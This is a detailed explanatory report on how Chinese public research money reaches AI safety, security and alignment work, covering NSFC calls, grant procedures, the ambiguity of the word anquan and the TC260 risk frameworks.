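# Chinese State Funding for AI Safety, Security and Alignment Research

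## How does Chinese public research money reach AI safety work?

Chinese state funding for AI safety is central or local government money that pays researchers to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through faults, misuse or loss of human control. The same programs also fund related work on AI security, which protects AI systems and their data from attack, and alignment, which tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. No official budget line covers any of this work. The money comes from general science programs that also fund gravitational-wave detectors and crop breeding, so anyone looking for safety projects has to identify them by title or research target. This is difficult, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security.

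### The channels

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main funder of basic research. Academics apply through their universities, often proposing their own topics, but the NSFC also runs themed research plans. One of these plans, set out in the *2026 Guide for the Major Research Plan on Explainable and Generalisable AI Methods*, targets the poor robustness and explainability of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

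The New Generation AI megaproject is the central government's main AI research program. It pays for specified results and sets numerical targets for each task. The National Key Research and Development Program (the Key Research Program) is a broader collection of themed programs, each led by a ministry or agency. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened calls on intelligent robots, blockchain, advanced computing and other themes (*Notice on the 2024 Application Guides for 16 Programs*). The NSFC (2024) led ten more programs.

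Local governments run their own competitions, and some also supplement national ones. Under Guangzhou's 2025 guide for "replacement support" projects, the city offers 1 million yuan to a firm that reached the last round of a Key Research Program contest but was not funded for reasons such as a shortage of central government money.

The state-linked association best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Such a network may coordinate research without having any grants to give.

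Defence bodies have an interest in reliable and secure AI, and propaganda bodies have an interest in models that keep to the Party's line. The civilian programs also have links to defence. The megaproject office's *Application Guide for the First Batch of Public Projects* (2026) lists wider use of AI in national defence among its aims. The *Notice on 2026 Projects of the New Materials Megaproject* (2025), a call from a sister program, was sent to two bodies under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, among others.

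### Who sets the priorities since 2023

Until 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) planned the big programs and handed out much of the money through agencies it owned. Scientists had complained about this for years. In 2004, the biologist Rao Yi and two co-authors argued that MOST's administrators controlled vast sums without the expertise to judge the work. According to *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), a 2018 reform tried to separate planning from handing out the money but fell short.

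In March 2023 the national legislature passed a larger reform. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, created a Central Science and Technology Commission inside the Communist Party. The commission determines national strategic research tasks and major projects and coordinates military with civilian science. MOST became its executive office. Naughton and colleagues expected Xi Jinping to chair the commission, but its director is Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024).

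MacroPolo argues that the commission can allocate funding as well as set policy, and that it has used MOST to make other ministries adopt rules acknowledging the commission's oversight of Key Research Program projects. At least one rulebook fits that account, since the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2024), which runs its own program, gave the commission's decisions as the first basis for its rules.

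MOST shrank, keeping the megaprojects, the national laboratories and basic research policy but passing sector planning to the ministries for agriculture, health, industry and other sectors, as *People's Daily* reported in *Restructuring the Ministry of Science and Technology* (2023). It would also stop helping to evaluate and manage individual projects, according to Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023).

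Four grant-managing agencies left the ministry, and the two largest went to the NSFC. The High-Tech Research and Development Center, which ran most of the important projects in the Key Research Program, had a science budget of 13.29 billion yuan in 2022 (about $1.9 billion, at the rate of 7 yuan to the dollar used from here on). The other agency had 5.56 billion yuan. The NSFC's own budget that year was 42.68 billion yuan, so Naughton and colleagues estimate that the money it oversees grew by about 40 percent.

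In a funding record, "through the NSFC" can now mean either a basic research grant from the foundation's own budget or a Key Research Program project that the foundation leads or manages. The NSFC still answers to MOST, so the separation from the ministry is only partial.

It is less clear who runs the AI megaproject day to day. In 2021, applicants phoned the High-Tech Center with questions. *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) listed a contact at the city's science commission. The 2026 guide mentions a lead unit several times but never names it. Shanghai may be managing the program for the whole country, or its commission may only be the contact for local applicants.

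### The life of a grant

Suppose a university team applies to the Key Research Program for funding to build a tool that detects when a language model deceives its users. The *Interim Measures for the Administration of the National Key Research and Development Program* (2024), issued by MOST and the Ministry of Finance, set out the basic rules. The megaproject works similarly, and its calls for proposals provide some of the details.

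**Priority setting.** First, someone must propose a theme that would cover the team's work. Ministries, local governments and companies can all do so. MOST weighs the proposals and sends its recommendations up for approval. The lead body (主责单位), usually a ministry, then writes an implementation plan with a budget estimate, which MOST and the finance ministry vet. Outsiders see very little at this stage. The rules don't require the plan to be published, even though it contains the figure outside analysts would most like to have, the estimated cost of the whole theme.

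**The application guide.** Each year the lead body publishes a call for proposals, known as the application guide (申报指南). It is normally the first document that the public can read, and it is the most useful because it lists the topics, the targets and often the number of projects. It does not always state the budget. In its *2020 Application Guide* for the AI megaproject, MOST allocated 560 million yuan ($80 million) of central money to 22 tasks, while the 2026 guide lists six tasks and gives no total budget.

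The full text of the guide can be hard to find. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), a university notice about the same call, gives the eligibility rules but sends staff to a login page or the research office for the full guide. South China Agricultural University's website has a copy with the university's watermark. The guide's title limits it to "public projects", which suggests that the program may also have non-public ones.

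In the megaproject call that MOST (2021) issued, each team's application had to go through one recommending body, such as a central ministry's science department, a provincial science authority or an approved industry association. The team's university first filed a pre-application of about 3,000 characters. MOST published the list of recommending bodies, but the notice does not provide for publishing the applications.

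A professional agency (专业机构) runs the competition on behalf of the lead body. In the 2021 call, a first round of written review cut the field to three or four times the number of projects on offer, and the remaining teams then defended their proposals by video. If a topic open to competition attracted no more teams than it had places, the process stopped there. The experts who wrote the guide could not apply, and MOST attached their names to the call. The public does not get a list of losing proposals, so if a program ends up with few safety projects, an outsider cannot tell whether few teams applied or reviewers turned many down.

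The lead body approves the winners, and the agency signs a task contract (任务书) with the team's university. Classified projects also require a secrecy agreement. Funders differ in what they publish, and sometimes two documents have to be combined to get the full picture. The Shanghai science commission's 2025 award list for basic research on general-purpose AI models gives project numbers, titles, institutions, leaders and dates, but no amounts. The amounts are in the call for proposals that the commission issued with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in April 2025, which offered 500,000 yuan ($71,000) each for up to two projects on robots that learn by exploring. The award list includes two such projects, so Shanghai apparently committed 1 million yuan to the topic. Both started in November 2025, four months later than the date given in the call.

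This kind of reconstruction is often impossible for the large national projects. The 2026 megaproject call allows up to ten institutions to share one project, so even if the project's total funding were known, each institution's share would not be.

The state pays out research funding according to the contract and the project's progress, and payments can come in advance, afterwards or at milestones. Guangzhou's scheme, for example, pays 60 percent after the contract is signed and 40 percent after the project passes a checkpoint. The state may therefore end up paying less than it awarded. The Key Research Program rules do not require individual payments to be published.

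**Evaluation.** Within six months of the project's end, the lead body has the agency check the results against the contract. The project either passes or fails, and the university receives the grade. Within three years, MOST checks whether anyone uses the results. The rules don't require anyone to tell the public which projects failed.

**Grant acknowledgement.** Finally, the team must include the program's name ("National Key R&D Program of China" in English) and its project number in its published results. This acknowledgement is often the easiest trace of the funding to find, because anyone can search the papers. It does not include an amount, and a classified project may produce no open papers.

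An NSFC grant follows a shorter path. The researcher writes the proposal, and the host institution (依托单位), normally a university or institute, checks and submits it and takes responsibility for the money. The NSFC's *2025 Project Guide* bars secret or sensitive information from applications. Classified work is therefore unlikely to appear among the foundation's ordinary grants, and its absence there is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

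### State-allocated and matching funds

Chinese application guides often divide a project's budget into state-allocated funds (国拨经费), which the central government pays, and matching funds (配套经费), which the applicant, a company, or a local government has to add. In the megaproject office's 2026 guide, the ratio of matching to state-allocated funds is at least 4:1 for all six tasks.

Suppose the central government puts 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) into a project that tests AI agents for dangerous behaviour. Under the 4:1 rule, others must add at least 40 million yuan ($5.7 million), bringing the total to at least 50 million. State funding is 10 million if a private company supplies the match, but all 50 million if a city government does. A journalist may therefore report a 50-million-yuan state project while an analyst records the same grant as 10 million.

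It is also unclear whether a company must provide the 40 million in new cash or can count staff time and computers it already owns, because the guide does not define what counts as a match. If existing resources count, the match might add little research that would not have happened anyway.

The required ratio of matching funds to state money used to be lower. The 2020 guide set a minimum of 2:1 for general AI technologies and for applications, and 1:1 for sensors and chips. The Shanghai science commission's *Notice on the 2022 AI Science and Technology Support Projects* (2022) also set a lower minimum, requiring a firm leading a project on AI theory to match the city's money at least 1:1. A high ratio probably favours work with a commercial partner. A company that sells AI to hospitals has a reason to pay for better error detection, but a university group working on alignment theory may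 struggle to find anyone to contribute four yuan for each yuan from the state.

### Public money outside the grants

Even a complete list of grants would leave out much of what the state pays, most clearly salaries. NSFC grants can cover graduate students, postdocs, visiting scholars and people hired for the project, but not a professor's regular salary. The university pays that, and at a public university part of the money comes from the state. If a professor spends half their time on alignment for three years, the salary for that time could exceed the value of a small grant.

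Safety spending from laboratory core budgets is even harder to trace. A laboratory with a block of public money can move ten researchers onto safety testing without a call for proposals, a review or a project number. Its published accounts, if there are any, may show only a total for staff or research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is harder to classify because it does its own research and also helps the city choose topics for other people's grants.

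Grant budgets may also omit computing subsidies. An NSFC applicant can charge computing equipment and software to the grant, and the budget form has a line for money from other sources. But if a city gives a laboratory discounted access to a public data center, it isn't clear that the discount counts as money, so the applicant may not report it. Computing could be one of the bigger costs of experiments on large models.

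These gaps make a count of grants too low, while double counting inflates it. Naughton and colleagues quote a Chinese commentary on researchers who took one project, changed its name and emphasis, and applied to several ministries for support. The NSFC now makes applicants disclose related funding and bans duplicate applications, but one group can still legitimately hold grants from the NSFC, a ministry and a city at once and list all three under a single safety paper. Adding up the full value of those grants would overstate AI safety funding, because most of the money paid for other work.

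## What does anquan mean, and how does it change what is counted?

*Anquan* means both safety and security, so a grant for AI *anquan* (人工智能安全) could be for either. The word appears in the Chinese terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全), and it is also the everyday word for safety on a road or a building site.

According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, *anquan* clearly means safety at the international AI safety summits but means both safety and security inside China. The analysis also notes that CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a framework for AI security in 2018, before today's AI safety community had formed. CAICT was concerned with more than hacking, and its white paper, translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"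 (Excerpts)* (2019), begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and decades of public worry about AI itself. By January 2026, CAICT was describing AI *anquan* as harder to test than traditional network and data security.

### How translators choose

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and has translated *anquan* into English in different ways. It used "safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) but "security" in the title of a standard on generative AI. Other translations differ from TC260's. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, by a lawyer (Mark, 2024), uses "security" in the framework's title. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the standard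 as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* but used "safety" in most of the text.

Official English usage may be moving towards "safety". According to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, the official English text of a major Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight to ensure the "safety" of AI, where some earlier translations had "security". This wording is better evidence of how Beijing wants foreigners to read its policy than of what it funds.

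Searching English project titles for "safety" would pick up some security projects and miss some safety ones. It is better to start from the Chinese text and, where possible, from what the research team has to deliver.

### The words around anquan

Calls for proposals often use other terms alongside *anquan*, and most of these are ambiguous too. 可信 (trustworthy) is the loosest. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), US experts include transparency, explainability and reliability under it, and acknowledge that a testable definition is still being developed. TC260's principles for trustworthy AI also include human control and value alignment.

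可控 (controllable) can describe an AI system or the text it generates. In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, written for the Chinese side of the same expert dialogue, Li Qiang (2025) says people have lost control of an AI system when it stops working towards the goals they intended, or when they can no longer supervise it and intervene. But Li also quotes TC260 on guardrails that keep generated content controllable and compliant. A "controllable language model" could therefore be one that people can shut down or one that doesn't generate banned content.

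内生安全 (endogenous security) usually refers to protection built into a system from the start, but it can also describe where a risk comes from. Jia Kun and colleagues (2026), in a Chinese engineering journal, divide the risks of language models into endogenous risks, which arise from a model's internal complexity, and application risks, which arise when people use it. TC260 translates the endogenous kind as "inherent safety" risks. In either use, a reader can't tell from the term alone whether a project is about attackers.

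对齐 (alignment) means roughly what it does in English, but 价值观对齐 (value alignment) does not specify whose values the model should have. TC260 lists value alignment among the ways to prevent loss of control, while a national standard for generative AI starts from the Party's "core socialist values". A project can also work on alignment without using the word. For example, Li quotes a white paper on AI agents that attributes some misbehaviour to 目标函数失配, a mismatch in the goal the agent pursues.

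内容安全 (content security) normally means finding and blocking forbidden information, but the label can also cover other work. CAICT and an industry alliance built a 2024 benchmark around ethics, data security and content security. Concordia AI found that it included questions about hazardous chemicals and about whether a model had anti-human inclinations.

### What TC260 lists as anquan risks

TC260's framework is a good guide to how much "anquan" can cover, though it is not binding and allocates no money. The 2024 version lists 26 risks, half inherent in the technology and half arising from its use. Under the previous section's definitions of safety and security, they sort as follows.

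| Group | Number | Risks in the 2024 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | Poor explainability; weak robustness; unreliable output; bad data labelling; faults in transport, finance and other services; help with cyberattacks; help with crime; help with weapons; loss of control |
| Security | 8 | Theft of and tampering with models; adversarial attacks; data leaks; backdoors; attacks on computing infrastructure; supply chain disruption; staff leaking secrets to chatbots; flaws inherited from reused models |
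| Content | 5 | Harmful or illegal output; unlabelled fakes; improper or poisoned training data; "information cocoons"; cognitive warfare |
| Rights and society | 4 | Biased algorithms; illegal data collection; wider social discrimination; disruption of the social order |

Some entries could go in another category. Robustness covers both changing conditions and malicious interference, and the entry on training data covers both banned material and poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data. The supply chain entry is largely about other countries' export restrictions, a national security problem that research into how models behave would not address.

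### How the later versions treat loss of control

The 2024 framework lists 26 risks. Loss of control is the last, in a group of three "ethical" risks. TC260 gives it one sentence about AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the September 2025 version added a third category of risk for wider effects on society, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, this category includes the warning about AI escaping human control. The warning closely follows the 2024 sentence but adds a clause about sudden leaps in intelligence.

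TC260 changed more in the rest of the document, making the prevention of loss of control a governing principle and adding an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that human control comes first in that appendix, and that the proposed countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework also asks developers to test their models regularly for signs that developers could lose control of them.

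In the 2025 text, TC260 also uses "loss of control" (失控) for the risk that terrorists might get knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from a model. In that case, the AI is obeying its user. Both meanings are frontier risks, but they need different research, and a project title containing 失控 could refer to either. Li found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI.

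TC260 released the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and raises the possibility that AI's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents. But CNR's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC center that helped draft the framework, said China still lacks tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Most of these tests concern ordinary AI security. Official concern about loss of control has clearly grown, but the demand for testing may not have shifted with it.

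### Five classes for counting

From here on, funded projects fall into five classes, each with a test question.

| Class | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frontier risk and alignment | Does the work help to keep capable general-purpose AI under human control, acting as people intend, or unable to assist biological or cyber attacks? | Detecting when a language model deceives its users |
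| 2. Robustness, interpretability and reliability | Does the work make AI fail less often, or make its failures easier to understand, when nobody is attacking it? | Reducing false statements by a medical model |
| 3. Security of models and data | Does the work protect an AI system, its data or its users from hostile action or leaks? | Finding backdoors in a downloaded model |
| 4. Content security and political value alignment | Does success mean detecting, blocking or not generating material that Chinese rules forbid? | Filtering political speech from a chatbot's answers |
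| 5. Law, ethics and governance | Is the main subject a rule, a right or an effect on society? | Studying who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes |

Projects that only use AI as a security tool, such as malware detection or facial recognition for police, fall outside all five classes. They may appear under *anquan* in a funding list, but they don't make AI itself safer.

The 26 risks of 2024 show how much the choice of classes affects the total. Three belong in class 1 (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control), five in class 2, eight in class 3, six in class 4 and four in class 5. Suppose a funder paid 1 million yuan for one project on each risk. An analyst who counted everything under *anquan* would report 26 million yuan ($3.7 million) of AI safety funding. One who counted only class 1 would report 3 million ($430,000), and one who added class 2 would report 8 million ($1.1 million).

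### Mixed topics

Many projects have several aims. Their class depends on the targets in the application guide or contract, because the state checks the finished project against those. The class with the most targets is the project's primary class, and any others are secondary. If class 1 ties with another class, the other one is primary, which keeps the estimate for frontier work cautious. In any other tie, the primary class is the one whose target appears first in the document.

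Each project's whole budget counts toward its primary class, because public documents seldom show how a project divides its money between tasks. The low total for each class covers only projects for which it is primary, and the high total adds those for which it is secondary. Only the low totals can be added together, because some budgets appear in more than one high total.

A 10-million-yuan project for a "trustworthy and controllable language model" might have two targets for reducing false statements, one for resisting data theft, and one for filtering banned political content. The full 10 million yuan would count in both the low and high totals for class 2, but only in the high total for each of classes 3 and 4.

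Three kinds of project need a closer look:

- Robustness work belongs in class 2 if the model has to cope with bad weather or unfamiliar data, and in class 3 if it has to resist an attacker.
- Work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions, depends on what the restrictions guard. Weapons knowledge puts it in class 1 and forbidden speech in class 4. If the document doesn't specify, it goes in class 3.
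- Value alignment belongs in class 1 if the target is human intent or oversight, and in class 4 if it is ideology or core socialist values. If the document doesn't say whose values it means, the project enters the high totals of both classes and the low total of neither.

Often only a title survives. If it fits more than one class, the project again enters only the high totals.

### The dispute over definitions

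In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville argues that Western researchers overestimate how much China agrees with them on AI safety. The national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. One set of sample test questions treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that foreign observers took as a sign of convergence, but ten of the companies had also contributed to these standards. Sheehan and Singer are more impressed by China's growing attention to frontier risks, but they agree that control of political content has been the main reason for its binding AI rules.

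Colville is writing about standards, but the same objection applies to funding. A total that included political filters would count work that many foreign readers would call censorship as Chinese state spending on safety.

A narrow definition, though, can leave out work that is useful against frontier risks. Ng argues in *AI Policy in China* that regulators could adapt tools they built for other purposes. Companies already have to register their models and assess them for safety, so the government could also ask them to test whether the models can help with biological weapons. Similarly, a research team that learns to block banned slogans could train the same kind of filter to block instructions for making a nerve agent.

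Even a narrow count has to include some of this wider work. Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, according to Concordia AI's database. The papers focused mainly on alignment and robustness, and much robustness research would fall in class 2 or 3.

However, a tool's potential for reuse doesn't show that anyone has reused it. In February 2024, TC260 told providers of generative AI to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but it set no concrete tests for them. When it turned the document into a draft national standard that May, it removed those risks, according to Ng. Money for content filters therefore shouldn't count towards frontier safety unless the project itself targets frontier risks. The case for including reliability and model security is stronger, because methods for finding hidden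 backdoors or tracing how a model reached its answer may also help detect deception.

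## What AI safety research does the National Natural Science Foundation pay for?

The NSFC asked for alignment research in at least two calls for proposals in 2024, in January and December. Neither call was mainly about safety, and their total budgets were small, at 3 million yuan ($430,000) and 35 million yuan ($5 million). The foundation also has a larger research plan on explainable AI, but most of its money goes to topics other than safety. Each year the foundation makes tens of thousands of ordinary grants on topics that researchers choose. Those could easily include more safety work than the special calls do, but this is much harder to check.

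The amounts below are what the NSFC planned to spend when it invited proposals, so the final awards may differ. Most cover only direct costs, not university overheads.

### The generative AI call of January 2024

The NSFC took applications for "basic research on generative AI" for five days in January 2024. It planned to fund six projects at 500,000 yuan ($71,000) each, all running from March 2024 to February 2025. Applicants had to choose one of six directions:

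1. how large models acquire new abilities
2. more efficient model architectures
3. cheaper training and use
4. value and safety alignment
5. automatic evaluation
6. models for particular industries

For the alignment direction, the NSFC wanted techniques that match human value preferences, work in new situations and hold up against adversaries. The techniques should make models less harmful and more effective, and the alignment algorithms should be stable in training and reliable in use.

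This direction belongs in class 1 (frontier risk and alignment), because its stated target is human preferences and the call does not mention ideology or core socialist values. But the NSFC doesn't define "harmless", and a Chinese team could reasonably take it to exclude banned political content, so the high total for class 4 (content security and political value alignment) also includes this direction.

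The evaluation direction fits best in class 2 (robustness, interpretability and reliability). It covers factual accuracy, logic, usefulness, instruction-following, the handling of long documents and safety. The first direction also involves some interpretability, since teams were to build tools for analysing how models learn from examples and reason in steps. But its purpose was to make models better at complex tasks, so it counts only towards the high total for class 2.

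If the NSFC funded one of the six projects in each of the six directions, alignment got one project and 500,000 yuan. But the NSFC didn't promise to divide the projects evenly, and it could have funded two in one direction and none in another.

Half a million yuan might pay for a few students and some computing, and a year is short for basic research. Applicants needed a senior academic title, and the grant did not count towards the limit on how many NSFC projects one person can hold. These terms probably favoured established groups that wanted extra money for work they had already begun.

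### The data science and AI call of December 2024

The second call, "frontier exploration of data science and AI", was more than ten times as large. The NSFC set aside 35 million yuan for 10 to 15 projects running from January 2025 to December 2026, with an average of 2 to 3 million yuan ($290,000 to $430,000) each. It wanted research that did not blindly compete for computing power, and it encouraged teams to test their work on Chinese hardware and software.

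The call has 12 directions. Four are on data, five are on generative AI, and three come under the heading "AI governance and safety".

| Safety direction | What the NSFC asked for | Primary class | Also in the high total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy human-AI interaction | Study the security and privacy risks of AI agents, alone and in groups; measure those risks; develop attacks that transfer between systems; build a framework for testing agents | 3 | 2 |
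| Inherently safe and controllable models | Explain why models are fragile; visualise what their neurons do; protect copyright with watermarks and fingerprints; detect and correct abnormal behaviour | 2 | 3 |
| Content identification and value alignment | Recognise AI-generated content; study safety alignment, red teaming and alignment with values and ethics; test for unfairness and repair it | 4 | 1 and 5 |

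The first direction is mostly about security. The NSFC bases it on the many kinds of attack that agents built on large models face, and doesn't mention agents that deceive their users or escape control. A team could still include those risks in its testing framework, because the call leaves the list of risks open.

For the second direction, the call sets no targets for human oversight, shutdown or the goals a model pursues, although "inherently safe and controllable" in the title suggests research on keeping AI under human control. Much of it is about proving who owns a model. The work on neurons is real interpretability research, and the detection of abnormal behaviour might also be useful against frontier risks, though it isn't clear whether the abnormal behaviour is the model's or the user's.

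The third direction is the call's clearest request for alignment work, but it is hard to classify because it has three parts of roughly equal weight: detecting generated content, aligning models and making them fair. The NSFC doesn't specify whose values the models should follow. Under the tie rules, class 4 is primary because content detection comes first, and alignment counts only in the high total for class 1. This understates the direction's relevance to alignment. If the money were divided equally among the three parts, each project of average size would add 0.7 to 1 million yuan ($100,000 to $140,000) to class 1.

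Even that might overstate how much alignment research the NSFC funds, because it told applicants that they didn't have to cover everything in a research direction. A winning team could spend two years on detecting fake videos and do no work on alignment.

At the stated average grant size, the full 35 million yuan would fund about 12 to 15 projects, or roughly one per direction. The three safety directions would then get 6 to 9 million yuan ($860,000 to $1.3 million) together. As in the first call, the NSFC did not reserve money for any particular direction.

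Some reliability work also appears outside the safety heading. One data direction covers building more reliable datasets so that models make fewer false statements, and another covers learning methods that tolerate wrong labels and generalise better. Both are class 2 and would add another 4 to 6 million yuan if each won one project. One of the generative AI directions might worry a safety researcher, because the NSFC wanted models with humanlike personalities that can sense and regulate the emotions of individuals and groups, with psychological counselling as a test case.

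The tilt towards security may partly reflect who runs these competitions. Both calls list the same three phone numbers for the NSFC's Department of Information Sciences, and the first call names the department's Division II. Staff from that division wrote *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the previous year's grants. Five of its nine authors, including the division's director, Wu Guozheng, list information security among their research interests. This is only suggestive, since outside experts review the proposals.

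### The research plan on explainable AI

The major research plan on explainable and generalizable AI has more money than either call. Its stated scientific aims are the same in the 2024 and 2026 guides, and they begin with deep learning's poor robustness and explainability. Most of class 2 is about those two problems, so the plan could in principle be China's largest basic research program on reliable AI.

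NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), which CSET translated, and the 2026 guide give the planned amounts. "Cultivation" projects are small and exploratory, "key support" projects build on earlier results, and "integration" projects are large and aimed at applications.

| Year and type | Projects (about) | Yuan per project | Duration | Total in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
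| 2025 cultivation | 15 | 400,000 | 3 years | 6 million |
| 2025 key support | 6 | 3 million | 4 years | 18 million |
| 2025 integration | 3 | 8–12 million | 4 years | 24–36 million |
| 2026 key support | 5 | 2 million | 3 years | 10 million |
| 2026 integration | 4 | 3–5 million | 3 years | 12–20 million |

The plan's funding therefore fell by about half, from 48–60 million yuan ($6.9–8.6 million) in 2025 to 22–30 million ($3.1–4.3 million) in 2026, and the small exploratory grants disappeared.

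Much of the work applies AI to science, medicine and engineering. These fields accounted for 7 of the 17 topics in 2025, including virtual cells, rare diseases and proteins that survive extreme heat, and 7 of the 11 in 2026. One of the 2026 integration projects must produce at least three prototype engines for aircraft or spacecraft, with different levels of thrust.

Some of these topics do involve explainable models, such as those for chemical reactions and for diagnosing rare diseases in the 2025 guide. A diagnostic model that can show its reasons would help doctors, and such a project could count in the high total for class 2. A more readable model of a chemical reaction, however, contributes little to AI safety.

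The general AI topics are more promising. In 2025, one set of cultivation projects covered the theory of deep learning, including "grokking", in which a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Another covered how large models reason through several steps. A key support topic combined neural networks with formal logic to make AI systems more reliable, mainly by proving theorems. One integration topic, on a new architecture for large models, included a study of why training a model to predict the next word works so well.

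The 2026 guide has two comparable topics, both integration projects. One team has to explain what happens inside neural networks during training, including whether they tend to memorise or reason, and test its findings on models with at least a billion parameters. The other has to build a "world model", which predicts how a physical scene will develop, and use it to control robots. The targets include:

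- breaking key physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy, in no more than 5 percent of cases
- coping better with rare events
- planning within risk limits
- succeeding in at least 85 percent of attempts at tasks such as navigation and handling objects

If the NSFC spreads the cultivation grants evenly and funds one project for each of the other topics, these general topics receive about 13 to 17 million yuan in 2025 and 6 to 10 million in 2026, or roughly 30 percent of the plan's money each year. This is a high total for class 2. Reliability or understanding is one of several aims in most of these projects, so the low total would be far smaller and might be zero in 2026.

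None of the money is clearly for class 1. Neither guide has a target for deception, human oversight or loss of control. A keyword search for 对齐 (alignment) would wrongly count a medical pathology project in the 2026 guide as alignment research. In that project, the word means matching microscope slides with the written reports and other data about the same patient.

The NSFC wants the 2026 team to use the theory to tune training and to design an architecture that beats the standard one. Better knowledge of how a model stores facts and reasons could also eventually help someone find out whether it is deceiving its users, which is a reasonable argument for giving the theoretical work more credit. But the NSFC's selection rules give priority to new AI methods and to uses of AI in science, so a proposal that applied the same theory to deception would have no particular advantage.

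### Major projects, joint funds and unusual ideas

The NSFC's biggest grants in computing and electronics seem to support less AI safety research than its smaller calls. In 2025 the Department of Information Sciences published ten topics for major projects and planned to fund six of them at up to 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) each, or up to 90 million in all. None of the ten is about AI safety. They include detecting hidden underground and underwater objects from space, recycling electronic waste, making memory chips, and identifying and blocking signals from "non-cooperative" satellite internet services. Any one of these projects could receive more than the three safety directions of the December 2024 call combined.

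One part of a separate research plan on intelligent software is relevant. In its 2025 guide, the NSFC asked for research on ways to verify and maintain software whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. This is class 2 work and could apply to programs built around AI models.

Joint funds, to which the NSFC and a partner both contribute, are another possible source. Their guides include problems that the partner needs to solve. The 2025 fund with local governments offered about 2.6 million yuan ($370,000) per project over four years. The 2026 fund with companies offered the same for key support projects and about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for integration projects. The first fund's guide begins with farming topics for Guangzhou and the second's with plastics for the oil company CNPC, but a technology company or a city with a large AI industry could pay for safety research in the same way.

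Such a grant would be hard to count because the guides don't state how much each partner contributes. As with matching funds, a private partner's share is not state money. But CNPC is state-owned, so its contribution is public money in a looser sense, even if it never passes through a science budget.

Alignment researchers with unusual ideas might do better under a newer scheme for "major non-consensus projects". The Department of Information Sciences invited suggestions, due by 19 September 2026, for research that is important, risky and so disputed that ordinary reviewers would probably reject it. Grants are generally worth 1 to 10 million yuan ($140,000 to $1.4 million) and last up to five years. Much of alignment theory would fit that description, though the reviewers might not see it as important. The department also invited ideas from its whole field, from AI to chips.

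### Governance research

Work on AI law, ethics and management (class 5) would mostly fall under the NSFC's Department of Management Sciences or outside the foundation. The department planned four major projects in 2025, chosen from six topics, at up to 12 million yuan ($1.7 million) each. The first topic, managing low-carbon computing services, is mainly about energy and the allocation of computing power. The security risks it mentions are risks to the computing system.

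Researchers funded by the National Social Science Fund in the previous five years could not lead one of these projects until they had a certificate showing the earlier work was complete. They also could not apply to both funds in the same year. The two funds evidently draw on some of the same researchers, so a count of governance grants based only on NSFC records would miss part of the field.

The three NSFC officials named as contacts in the January 2024 call also co-wrote an article on global AI governance in the foundation's journal. In it, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) analysed 920 papers and recommended more work on privacy, transparent algorithms, using AI to govern AI, and a global framework for value alignment. The people who run the AI competitions therefore know the subject and consider it worth studying, but the article is not a spending plan.

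### Ordinary and young-scientist grants

The special calls are tiny next to the rest of the foundation's funding. In 2025 the NSFC supported 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan ($5.3 billion), an average of about 630,000 yuan ($90,000) each, according to *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* (Li Menghan, 2026). If one in a thousand of these projects were about AI safety and received average funding, together they would receive 37 million yuan. That is more than the whole December 2024 call and at least four times what its three safety directions were likely to get. The true share could be higher or lower.

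The ordinary grants also suit safety research better in some ways. Many of them come from the General Program, whose 2026 rules let researchers choose their own topics, so a professor who wants to study deceptive models can apply without waiting for a call on that topic. General Program grants also usually last four years, compared with one year for the January 2024 grants and two for the December ones.

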